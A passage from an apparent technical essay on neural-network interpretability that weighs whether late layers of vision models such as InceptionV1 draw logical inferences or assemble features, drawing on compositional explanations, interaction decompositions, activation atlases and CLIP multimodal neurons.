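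The search begins with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. For unit 483, this produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that added baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts and excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17.

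Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the formulas still match the units only loosely. If a unit and its formula each covered 1,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.099 would mean they shared only about 180. The score is low partly because the method counts a unit as active only in the top 0.5% of its responses. A concept that covers 5% of all pixels could score at most 0.1, even if the unit never responded to anything else.

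Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 were polysemantic. Of the 88, 50 had formulas that combined concepts related in meaning, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas that combined concepts that look alike but have little else in common, and 10 had formulas of the form "this AND NOT that".

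The first 78 units are weak evidence for the inference view. Mu and Andreas identify the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails. Its formula lists three things with rails because the dataset has no label for rails. In such cases, the OR comes from the limited set of labels, and the unit may detect a single visual pattern. The ten units with a negation are better candidates for inference, although they make up only about 8% of the sample. They also fit Goh's earlier finding that negative weights in InceptionV1 make detectors more specific.

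Later work found two further weaknesses in the method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, objected that the formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations. The same unit may follow a different pattern at lower activations, which still affect the layers above, so they searched for separate formulas for several ranges of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the step-by-step search, used because an exhaustive search would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations in Mu and Andreas's setting, may miss the best formula. A quite different formula could therefore fit a unit better than the published one.

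A greater limitation for the question about late layers is that Mu and Andreas examined only the last hidden layer. Without the same analysis of earlier layers, we can't tell whether negations and other logical forms become more common with depth. They also left out relations such as "above" and "below", so a unit that depended on spatial layout would have received a formula that contained no spatial relations.

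### Rules for whole decisions

Other researchers look for rules that lead from features to a class. In *VISIONLOGIC*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied one such method to two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. For each photograph, the method calculates how much each feature in the last layer adds to the logit of the predicted class. It then starts from the readout's constants and adds the features back one at a time, largest contribution first, until the predicted class has the highest score.

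Very few features are enough, with a median of three for ViT, four for ConvNeXt, seven for Swin and one for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features in its last layer. Geng and colleagues then turn each selected feature into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false. For a positive feature, the predicate is true if the activation reaches a threshold, which is the lowest activation at which the method had selected that feature for that class. The thresholds carry over well to new photographs, where between 97.4% and 98.9% of selected features that had a predicate for the class also met its threshold.

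To find out what a predicate refers to, Geng and colleagues blur part of the photograph and check whether the predicate becomes false. In a sample of 100 photographs for ResNet-50, they found a region that had this effect for 116 of 129 predicates, and inspection suggested that the predicates referred to concepts such as bird beaks and fox ears. The blurred regions were large, with a median of 46.3% of the image. Blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same area also worked for 105 of the 129 predicates, although the successful rectangles tended to be even larger. The 116 successes are therefore weaker evidence about where the concepts are located than they first appear.

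In this method, a weighted sum determines the decision, although the predicates make it look like an inference from a beak to a jay. The method selects features by their contributions to that sum, and the thresholds come afterwards. Geng and colleagues state that the selected features explain the network's predictions and do not assign classes by themselves. A predicate can also be true when its feature contributes little to the decision. In one ViT class, a predicate was true in 78.1% of the photographs, but the method selected its feature in only 10.0%. Even a correct rule may have a premise without a single meaning, since one ResNet-50 feature responds to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

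*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) goes further by combining predicates into formulas. It records which predicates are true for each example of a class and describes the class by the patterns that occur. In its example, five inputs produce the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101 over four predicates. A rule that allows exactly these patterns simplifies to "*p*<sub>1</sub> AND *p*<sub>2</sub> AND (*p*<sub>3</sub> OR *p*<sub>4</sub>)". The rule is a summary of five observations, though it looks like reasoning. Because *p*<sub>2</sub> is true of every example, it would appear in the rule even if it had no effect on the logit. *NEUROLOGIC* acknowledges that many predicates may have little relevance to how the network classifies, and describes them as "soft switches" that sometimes fire for other classes.

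According to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), a single AND usually describes a hidden neuron poorly, because many different combinations of inputs can activate it. The method therefore looks for M-of-N rules, such as "at least three of these five features are present", which include OR (one of N) and AND (N of N) as special cases. The paper favours these rules partly because their structure resembles that of a neural network, which adds up inputs and compares the total with a threshold. This similarity makes the rules more faithful to the network, but also harder to distinguish from a weighted sum.

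The word "inference" in a method's name is also weak evidence that late layers draw inferences. Wang, Cui and colleagues, in *Interpreting Bottom-up Decision-Making of CNNs via Hierarchical Inference*, trace a decision backwards from a scene to objects, then to parts, materials and colours. They randomly switch off units in one layer, record how a concept in the next layer changes, and use the results to fit each concept as a weighted sum of a few concepts from the layer below. This is inference in the sense that lower levels support higher ones, and it applies to colours and materials as much as to objects. Because the fitted model is linear, it would not contain an AND even if the network did.

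### From matching a rule to computing it

All of these methods begin with a network's behaviour and look for a rule that fits. A good fit is weak evidence that the network uses the rule, because very different calculations can produce the same behaviour. For example, *NN2Rules* (2022) breaks a network down completely into a list of rules that, by design, agrees with the network on every input. Perfect agreement therefore could not distinguish a network that reasons from one that does not.

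Something similar holds for methods that express a network's output as a sum of interactions. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) divides the score for one input into AND and OR effects among input variables, such as regions of a photograph. If a set of regions has an AND effect, the network as a whole behaves as though it contained an AND of those regions, though no single neuron has to compute it. Ten regions have 1,024 possible sets, so it is not surprising that their effects can add up to the right total. It would be more informative if a handful of sets accounted for nearly all of it. Even then, the method would not show in which layer the regions were combined. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) also cautions that there is no solid guarantee that such interactions represent meaningful concepts.

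Defenders of the inference view can reply that some of their evidence comes from intervening on the network, not just from fitting a rule to it. When Bau and colleagues switched off the snow and mountain detectors, the network became much worse at recognising ski resorts, so these detectors contribute to the classification.

Mu and Andreas used their formulas to choose edits to photographs. A unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", so they made the water in a photograph blue, and the top label changed to "grotto". The same edit worked on several other networks trained on Places365. Another unit, which contributed to "clean room", also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the label to "clean room", but only in the network they had analysed. These predictions are impressive because they would be hard to guess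 from the class names, but the examples are hand-picked, and Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on the formulas as causal proof.

These interventions show which features a decision depends on. They are weaker evidence of how the features combine, since a weighted sum can also fail to reach its threshold when one of two inputs is missing. To show that a unit computes a rule, an experimenter could replace the unit with the rule and check that the network still works, as researchers did with hand-built curve detectors. Mu and Andreas leave open whether their formulas could replace neurons in this way.

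*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) comes closest to such a test. It approximates the channels of several layers with a logic program and measures how accurately the program classifies. The program's accuracy correlates with the original network's, but chaining more layers together or reducing the activations of lower layers to a few discrete values loses information. If late layers draw inferences, true-or-false statements should work better near the top of the network, and the result points that way. But errors also accumulate along a chain of approximations, so a program that reaches further down would probably do worse even if true-or-false statements described every layer equally well.

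## When a weighted sum counts as an inference

Whether late layers draw inferences depends partly on what counts as one, and at least three meanings of the word matter here.

In the strictest sense, inference means applying a logical rule. For example, a rule might yield "there is a car" when "there is a wheel" and "there is a window" are both true, and nothing otherwise. A unit can apply such a rule only with a non-linear step such as a ReLU. The readout has no such step, so it can't apply the rule to the channel averages it receives, but any layer below it could.

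In a looser sense, inference means weighing evidence. For example, a doctor may treat each of two symptoms as evidence for a diagnosis, even if neither is necessary or conclusive. A weighted sum is enough to do this, so the readout counts as inference in this sense. So does every other weighted sum in the network, including the one inside a curve detector.

Statisticians also use "inference" to mean working backwards from an image to its probable hidden causes, such as an object and its pose. They start with a generative model, which specifies how those causes produce an image. According to two mathematical accounts, every convolutional layer performs this kind of inference.

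### Four ways to combine two features

Let *a* be 1 if a wheel detector is active and 0 if it isn't, and let *b* be the same for a window detector. A network can combine them in at least four ways:

| Wheels, *a* | Windows, *b* | AND: ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Sum: *a* + *b* | OR: max(*a*, *b*) | XOR: ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
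| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The interaction in the last row is the part of the response to both features that the separate responses leave unexplained:

$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

The interaction between two features is zero if their effects add up, positive if they count for more together, and negative if one makes the other redundant or cancels it. For features that are either 0 or 1, the interaction is also the coefficient of their AND in the function. OR is the sum of the two features minus their AND, and XOR is the sum minus twice their AND.

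The test can distinguish an AND from a sum, even though both are largest when wheels and windows are both present. An experimenter who looked only for the input that excites a unit most would get the same answer for both functions. But when only one feature is present, the sum gives 1 and the AND gives 0.

These labels hold only while the inputs stay between 0 and 1, and activations in InceptionV1 have no upper limit. If the wheel detector's activation is 2 and the window detector's is 0, the AND unit outputs 1, just as it does when both are 1. If wheel activations range from 1 to 2 and window activations from 0 to 1, the total never falls below zero, so the unit only adds. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a unit computes an AND from its weights alone, because they also need to know how strongly its inputs respond to real photographs.

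A network could avoid the problem by making its features nearly binary first. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which designs networks that compute many ANDs with few neurons, includes such a step. It takes two rounds of ReLU:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac14\big),\qquad x'=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2y)$$

Any *x* up to 1/4 becomes 0, and any *x* from 3/4 upwards becomes 1. A wheel activation of 2 becomes 1 and can no longer trigger the AND by itself. Finding steps like this in late layers but not in early ones would be good evidence for the inference view, since it would mean the network had begun to treat features as true or false.

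A layer can also compute an AND that no single unit computes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the Universal-AND problem, in which weighted sums of one layer of ReLU neurons must recover the AND of every pair of inputs. The inputs are 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, but the layer can have far fewer neurons than pairs because unrelated calculations can reuse the same weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already suggested that networks compute in superposition as well as store features in it. Its test case was the absolute value, which complex Gabors also compute and which gives the XOR column when applied to *a* − *b*. If late layers work like this, experimenters who measure interactions one neuron at a time will miss some of them. The readout only adds, but it could also recover ANDs that many mixed5b channels compute jointly.

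### Adding up evidence for a car

Suppose one photograph in 101 contains a car, so the odds before looking are 1:100. Suppose also that the wheel detector is 20 times as likely to be active in photographs with a car as in the others, and the window detector 30 times as likely. These two numbers are likelihood ratios. If both detectors are active, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by both ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

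$$\tfrac{1}{100}\times 20\times 30=6,\qquad -4.61+3.00+3.40=1.79=\ln 6$$

The odds are now 6:1 in favour of a car. If a silent detector counts as no evidence, a weighted sum with weights of 3.00 and 3.40 and a constant of −4.61 gives the correct log-odds in all four cases. If silence is also evidence, the weights and constant change, but the log-odds are still a weighted sum plus a constant. The readout has the same form. Because of the softmax, the difference between two logits is the log-odds between the two classes, so each channel can contribute evidence for one class over the other.

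The calculation is correct only if the features are conditionally independent, which means that among photographs with cars, seeing wheels makes windows neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among photographs without cars:

$$P(a,b\mid \text{class})=P(a\mid \text{class})\,P(b\mid \text{class})$$

For wheels and windows this is doubtful. Many of the wheeled things that aren't cars are buses and vans, which also have windows. In the extreme case, if windows added no information once wheels were present, the odds would stay at 20:100, or 1:5, and the weighted sum would overstate them thirtyfold. Training fits all the weights together, so it can reduce them to compensate, but the weights are then no longer the log-likelihood ratios of the separate features. A unit below the readout could also correct the double counting with a negative interaction.

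The same calculation can look like an AND to someone who sees only the label. In this example, the probability of a car is 17% with wheels alone, 23% with windows alone and 86% with both. If the network outputs "car" whenever the probability exceeds one half, its labels always match the rule "wheels AND windows". The interaction is 0.47 in probabilities but exactly zero in log-odds. So even when a rule fits a network's final decisions, as in Geng and colleagues' work, the readout may only be adding.

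The evidence reading is most informative as a quantitative claim. An experimenter could estimate from labelled photographs how much each channel changes the odds, then check whether the weights agree. Without such a check, almost any linear classifier counts as weighing evidence. So does a curve detector, because its weighted sum can be read as combining evidence from short arcs that a longer curve is present. Someone who defends the inference view only in this loose sense describes late layers correctly but doesn't distinguish them from mixed3b.

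### Every layer as a search for hidden causes

*A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016) derives the operations of a convolutional network from a model of how images arise. In the model's simplest version, each image patch has a class, a nuisance value such as position or pose, and a switch that is on or off. The patch *x* is a template *μ* plus random noise if the switch is on, and only noise if it is off. The template depends on the class and the nuisance value. Classifying a patch means finding the combination of class, nuisance value and switch state that best explains it.

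For Gaussian noise of variance *σ*² and a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, the "on" explanation beats the "off" explanation by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\mu\cdot x-\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert^2\Big)$$

in log-probability. If this is negative, "off" is the better explanation and scores zero, so choosing between the two amounts to a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Take a template of (1, 1) and a variance of 1. A patch of (0.9, 0.6) scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the template is probably there. A patch of (0.4, 0.2) scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the template may appear anywhere, trying it at every position is a convolution, and keeping the best position is max pooling.

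For a deep network, Patel and colleagues divide the nuisance variation into levels. Generation starts with the class and its overall pose and adds detail level by level until it reaches the pixels. Inference runs the other way, with one round of convolution, ReLU and max pooling per level. *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model* (2016) adds that this inference matches a network's forward pass under a non-negativity assumption. On this account, a curve detector infers an arc from edges the same way a late unit infers a car from its parts.

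The derivation is weakest at its last step. In the generative model, the template determines both the weights and the constant. Training a real network does not impose this constraint, so Patel and colleagues drop it, a step they call discriminative relaxation. The resulting network has the architecture of an inference procedure, but its weights need not correspond to any model of how images arise. The derivation also keeps only the best explanation, which suits max pooling better than the average pooling at the end of InceptionV1. *Sum-Product Networks* (2012), which introduces a different kind of probabilistic network, links average pooling to adding up the probabilities of alternatives, but it also states that convolutional networks "are not probabilistic".

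Patel and colleagues offer some evidence that convolutional networks perform inference. They trained a network to classify computer-generated images of objects such as cars and cats, and found that a weighted sum could also extract information about factors such as pose and lighting from its layers. This is consistent with the network inferring these factors in the process of identifying the object. They also trained a five-layer version of their generative model to recognise handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.89% of test images, against 0.81% for a comparable convolutional network, so inference in an explicit model can do this task about as well. But this doesn't show that the convolutional network had learned a generative model.

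They also predict that an image optimised for a class should contain several copies of the object in different poses. They report seeing this in AlexNet, VGGNet and GoogLeNet but don't show the data. Repeated copies are weak evidence, since GoogLeNet averages each channel over all positions before the readout, so repetition would raise the class score anyway. Averaging doesn't explain the variety of poses as easily, but a network with separate detectors for each pose could produce it without a generative model.

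Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, reach a similar view without probabilities. They assume that an image is a sum of a few small patterns, called atoms, from a large dictionary. The list of atoms and their strengths is itself a sum of a few larger patterns, and so on for as many layers as the network has:

$$X=D_1\Gamma_1,\quad \Gamma_1=D_2\Gamma_2,\quad\ldots,\quad \Gamma_{K-1}=D_K\Gamma_K$$

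Each *D* is a dictionary, and each *Γ* is a sparse list of strengths, with most entries zero. The *Γ*s are the hidden causes. A simple way to estimate them is to measure how well each atom matches the layer below, subtract a threshold *β*, and set negative results to zero. If *z* is the measured match, this computes ReLU(*z* − *β*), and repeating it layer by layer gives the forward pass of a convolutional network without pooling.

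How well this works depends on how similar the atoms are. Let *μ*(*D*) now stand for the largest overlap between any two atoms in a dictionary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The causes are unique if, in every neighbourhood of every layer, the number of active atoms is below

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{1}{\mu(D)}\Big)$$

An overlap of 0.1 allows up to five active atoms, and an overlap of 0.5 allows only one. The thresholding procedure needs stricter conditions. If the weakest active atom is half as strong as the strongest, an overlap of 0.1 allows only two active atoms, even without noise. Under these conditions, the procedure identifies the right atoms but only approximates their strengths, and the bound on the error grows with depth. Papyan and colleagues prove this for a two-sided version of the ReLU and check their results on artificial signals they built to satisfy the assumptions.

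Late layers of an ImageNet network probably violate these conditions. A layer with detectors for several similar dog breeds is likely to have at least two templates that overlap heavily, and one such pair makes the bound useless. The forward pass may still recover causes well, but the theorems then give no reason to expect it.

Neither account supports a change in the style of computation halfway up the network. If the accounts are right, assembling features and inferring their causes are the same activity described in two ways. Papyan and colleagues treat the final classifier as a separate, simple component that receives the inferred causes. This is almost the reverse of the inference view, because the step that produces the labels is the only one their account does not explain as inference.

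### Breaking a score into ANDs and ORs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University extends the two-feature test to many parts of an input. An experimenter divides a photograph into *n* regions and runs the network on every combination of visible and hidden regions, usually filling each hidden one with its average value over many images. Let *v*(*T*) be the network's log-odds for the correct class when only the regions in *T* are visible. The AND effect of a set *S* is then

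$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For two regions this is *v*(*ab*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅), the interaction from the table. Game theorists call the general formula the Harsanyi dividend, which measures what a coalition of players achieves beyond what its smaller coalitions do. The effects of all the subsets of *T* add up to exactly *v*(*T*).

*Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) concludes from this kind of result that a "logical model" built from AND and OR effects captures the network's "complete inference logic". That conclusion is too strong, because the totals would match even for a list of random scores.

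The choice between AND and OR is also partly a matter of description. The OR column of the table can be described with three AND effects (1 for wheels, 1 for windows and −1 for the pair) or with a single OR effect of 1 for the pair. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore split the network's score into two parts, describe one with ANDs and the other with ORs, and choose the split that minimizes the total size of all the effects. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that every OR effect is an AND effect under a different definition of the input. "At least one is present" means the same as "not all are absent", so changing what counts as present converts one into the other.

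The group's more substantial claim is that few effects matter. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tested three language models on sentences with ten words as the variables, which gives 1,024 possible AND effects. On average, only about 29 to 51 were salient, meaning larger than 5% of the largest. They also prove that effects will be sparse under three conditions:

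- No effect involves more than a certain number of variables.
- The average score rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- The average score doesn't fall too steeply as more of the input disappears. With *m*′ variables visible instead of *m*, it must keep at least a fraction (*m*′/*m*)<sup>*p*</sup> of its value.

In the language models, *p* was between about 0.9 and 1.5. At 1.5, hiding half of the input must leave at least 35% of the average score. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and the effects were also fairly sparse in the rest. Ren and colleagues emphasise that the proof doesn't depend on the architecture. They attribute sparsity to the task, which requires a network to handle partly hidden inputs.

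This generality is a drawback for the question about late layers, because it means sparse effects don't show that a network follows logical rules. A network that adds up ten regions, each with a fixed positive weight, meets all three conditions. Only ten of its 1,024 effects are non-zero, and each involves a single region. That makes it sparser than any of the language models, yet it contains no AND of two regions.

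Some simple rules, on the other hand, have many effects. Ren and colleagues mention a network that recognises sky if any of several patches is blue. With ten patches, that one OR becomes 1,023 AND effects. The logical rule that checks whether the number of active inputs is odd also has many effects. Even when the effects are few, they can mislead. The rule "at least three of these five features" has sixteen non-zero AND effects, which are 1 for each group of three, −3 for each group of four and 6 for all five. Ranking them by size puts the five-way AND first, although any three features are enough to satisfy the rule.

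In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), Cheng, Cheng and colleagues apply the method at different depths, which bears more directly on late layers. They trained a linear probe on each layer of small networks that classify handwritten digits or the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They then decomposed each probe's score into AND and OR effects between parts of the image and compared these effects with those at the final layer. At the final layer, about 22 effects per digit image and 46 per CIFAR-10 image were salient.

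Early and middle layers already contained most of the effects that the final layer used, along with many that it didn't. These redundant effects first became more common and then rarer, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that later layers mainly remove them. In ResNet-20, the later layers added almost nothing new. Effects involving many parts were more common in later layers than in early ones. They were less stable under small amounts of noise than effects involving fewer parts, and separately trained networks shared fewer of them.

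This result gives the inference view little support. If late layers began to join features by new rules, one would expect them to add many new interactions, not mostly remove old ones. But the result isn't strong evidence for the assembly view either, because the variables are image patches, not features such as wheels. An AND effect between two patches could come from a wheel detector that needs both halves of a wheel, or from a rule that needs a wheel and a window. As with any probe, the next layer may not use what the probe extracts.

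The network also responds to the flat patch of average colour that hides a region, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the results. Small random errors in the scores grow quickly with the size of the set, since the effect of a ten-region set combines 1,024 scores. To counter this, the method can adjust each score by up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the fully visible and fully hidden images, and it chooses the adjustments and the AND-OR split to make the effects as small as possible. Some of the sparsity in the layer-by-layer results may therefore come from the method. This matters less for Ren and colleagues' counts, which use only AND effects. They list distinguishing memorisation from logical reasoning among the problems not yet solved with interactions.

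A better experiment would use features as the variables. One could take a late unit that receives input from a wheel detector and a window detector, and measure its response with both detectors on, with each one switched off, and with both off. One could then calculate the interaction from these four responses, both before and after the ReLU. Repeating this for many pairs of features in every layer from mixed3a to mixed5b would test the inference view's prediction that interactions become more common once high-level features appear.

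## What feature visualisation shows in late layers, and how far it can be trusted

To measure how a wheel detector and a window detector interact, an experimenter first has to know which units detect wheels and windows. In late layers, this knowledge comes largely from optimised images and from the photographs that activate a unit most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that feature visualisation helps to answer what a network detects, but not how the network puts the pieces together. This is a reason for caution about the optimised images, which can look like direct evidence for one view or the other.

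### Optimised images of late units

Unit 409 of mixed4b is just below the late layers. Its optimised image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged into a single structure. This favours the assembly view, because optimising a unit that responded only to the presence of these parts would not push them into any particular arrangement. However, the arrangement could also come from the unit's inputs. If an eye detector in the layer below responds best to an eye surrounded by fur, the optimised image may resemble a face even if unit 409 adds up its inputs without regard to position. We can find where the arrangement comes from by examining the weights, since the image can't show it.

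Some optimised images have anatomy that no animal could have. Olah and colleagues describe the geometry of one such image, for a dog-head detector that responds to several poses, as impossible but informative. Such images seem to fit the inference view better, because a stored picture of a dog would not combine incompatible poses. But a unit that joins a template for left-facing heads to one for right-facing heads could also respond most to an image that contains both. The optimisation target can add to the effect, because researchers often maximise a channel's average over all positions, so every extra copy of a head raises the objective, whatever the unit computes.

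When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several different images for unit 55 of mixed4e, the polysemantic unit for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, they got animal faces as well as cars. Superposition explains this mixture better than inference does. On the inference view, a late unit can lack a characteristic look because different sights may support the same conclusion, but it is hard to think of a conclusion that both a cat's leg and the front of a car would support. Superposition is compatible with both the inference view and the feature-assembly view.

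Images optimised for a logit tend to show the object itself, often in several copies, as Patel and colleagues reported. The assembly view predicts this, since it treats a class as one more visual pattern. The inference view can explain it too. Optimisation keeps whatever raises the score, so if ears, fur and a snout each count as evidence for "labrador retriever", all of them should appear. The image doesn't show whether the network requires these features together, because the same input maximises both an AND of the features and their sum.

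The names people give these images also lose information. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. A rule such as "floppy ears and short fur, therefore labrador" would hide these differences. If the network does infer breeds from ears, it uses much finer distinctions than those words convey.

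### Atlases of whole layers

Single units are a small sample of a layer, and networks seldom use them alone. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore made maps of whole layers. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded every channel at one random position in each photograph. In mixed4c this gives a million lists of 512 numbers. An algorithm called UMAP then placed the lists on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. Finally, Carter and colleagues laid a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell, and optimised an image for each average. If *v* is the average and *h* is the activation that the image produces, the optimisation maximises

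$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{\,n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{\,n}}$$

This objective multiplies the usual product *h* · *v* by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between *h* and *v*. The product alone would give a high score to an image whose activations are strong but point only roughly in the right direction.

The atlas for mixed3b shows mostly textures and simple patterns. In mixed4c, the images show things such as eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share. One region shows only water, but it supports "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" as well as "lakeside". Another region shows people and supports "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". By mixed5b, the images correspond more closely to single classes. For example, sand and water appear separately in mixed4c and both support "sandbar", while a single image in mixed5b combines them.

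Carter and colleagues describe this as new concepts appearing out of combinations of old ones. The sandbar could be an assembled scene, or a conclusion drawn from sand and water. It could also be neither, because each position in mixed5b receives input from a larger part of the photograph than a position in mixed4c. One position may have its sand and water channels active at the same time, and an image optimised for the average would then show both even if no unit had combined them.

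In the atlas of mixed4d, three groups of activations support "fireboat", and Carter and colleagues summarise them as "Windows + crane + water". The window activations support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network seems to reuse a feature for different classes and rely on the rest of the scene to tell them apart, which looks a lot like weighing evidence.

The plus signs, however, come partly from the method. Carter and colleagues estimate how much an activation supports a class by multiplying each channel by the rate at which the logit rises with that channel, then adding up the results. This is accurate for mixed5b, because only averaging and a weighted sum follow. For mixed4d, the estimate replaces all the later layers with a linear approximation, which can make an AND look like a sum. In the earlier AND of wheels and windows, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), wheels get a contribution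 of 1 if both inputs are 1. If there are no windows, the unit outputs 0 and wheels get a contribution of 0. Over a set of photographs with wheels, half of which also have windows, the average contribution is 0.5, which looks like an ordinary weight.

### Baseballs, sharks and noodles

Carter and colleagues also used the atlases to find features that separate similar classes. To compare "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they arranged activations by how much more each one supported one class than the other. One activation on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Similarly, a feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball.

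This suggested an experiment in which Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". A weighted sum is enough to produce this sequence. Suppose the whale photograph starts with logits of 10 for whale, 9.5 for shark and 5 for baseball, and a patch of strength *x* adds *x* to shark and 3*x* to baseball. Shark then scores highest when *x* is between 0.5 and 2.25, and baseball scores highest above 2.25.

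Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two photographs out of five, or about half if they could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pasted pictures were not just covering up the original object. The success rate is impressive for patches people designed by looking at a map. But they chose the patches by hand, tested only InceptionV1, and report that not all comparisons between classes reveal such a patch.

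The baseball result supports the assembly view in one respect. The detector responds to red and white in a certain arrangement, and its score doesn't depend on whether the pattern is teeth or stitching. If the activation stands for the statement "there are shark's teeth here", that statement is easy to make false. Another pair of classes supports the inference view. Noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", perhaps because the training set had more photographs of woks with noodles in them. Noodles are not part of a wok, so the network uses them as evidence, although adding a patch of noodles to lower the "frying pan" score worked less well than the other patches did.

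An atlas has further limits as evidence about how features combine. It shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging hides how each combination breaks down into separate features, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge. The layout also depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm, and nothing connects a region in one layer's atlas to a region in the next layer's.

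### Units that respond to a meaning

The features most unlike visual templates come from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) examines versions of CLIP that process images with a convolutional network. One unit near the top responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and images of the written word "spider". These have no shape in common. Only their meaning explains why they belong together, even if the unit detects them with separate templates, such as one for legs and another for letters, as a defender of the assembly view could argue.

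Goh and colleagues also expressed ImageNet classes as weighted sums of a few such units by training a linear probe with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. "Piggy bank", for example, was largely a finance unit plus a porcelain unit. They applied a similar method to words for emotions, and "intimate" was roughly a soft smile unit plus a heart unit, minus an illness unit. The finance unit also responds to strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could change its label to "piggy bank".

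These sums are some of the most appealing evidence for the inference view because they read almost like definitions, and the negative term even rules something out. But they support only the looser sense of inference, since a weighted sum contains no interactions between its terms. The penalty also favours short formulas, so their brevity is weaker evidence about CLIP than it seems. CLIP's training also encouraged these units in a way that InceptionV1's did not, because its captions use the same words for a photograph, a drawing and a logo. The result shows that the top of a convolutional network can represent meanings, but not that a network trained on 1,000 labels does so.

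### What a single best image leaves out

A single optimised image can hide a unit's other triggers, making a unit that applies a rule look like one that detects a shape. Producing several different images helps, as it did for unit 55. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do this by penalising similarity between the images, but the penalty can introduce features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so an unusual image doesn't always show a second trigger.

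Inhibition is harder to see in feature visualisations. The inference view predicts that evidence for one conclusion should suppress rival conclusions, which in a ReLU network requires negative weights. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a banana detector that must ignore duck bills, which are also long and yellow. The image that activates such a detector most strongly will show bananas, but not the features that inhibit its response to bills.

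The obvious response is to optimise in the opposite direction and look for the image that inhibits the unit most. But because of the ReLU, the network never uses the difference between a slightly negative total and a very negative one. Some invented numbers for the banana detector show where inhibition does matter:

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Total | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
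| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banana | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Most inhibiting image | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Duck's bill | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the output would change only for the duck's bill, from 0 to 6. Hamblin and colleagues call images of this kind maximally tense, because they strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. To find them, they multiply the activation *h<sub>i</sub>* of each input by the rate at which the unit's total *f* changes with it. They then add up the positive and negative results separately:

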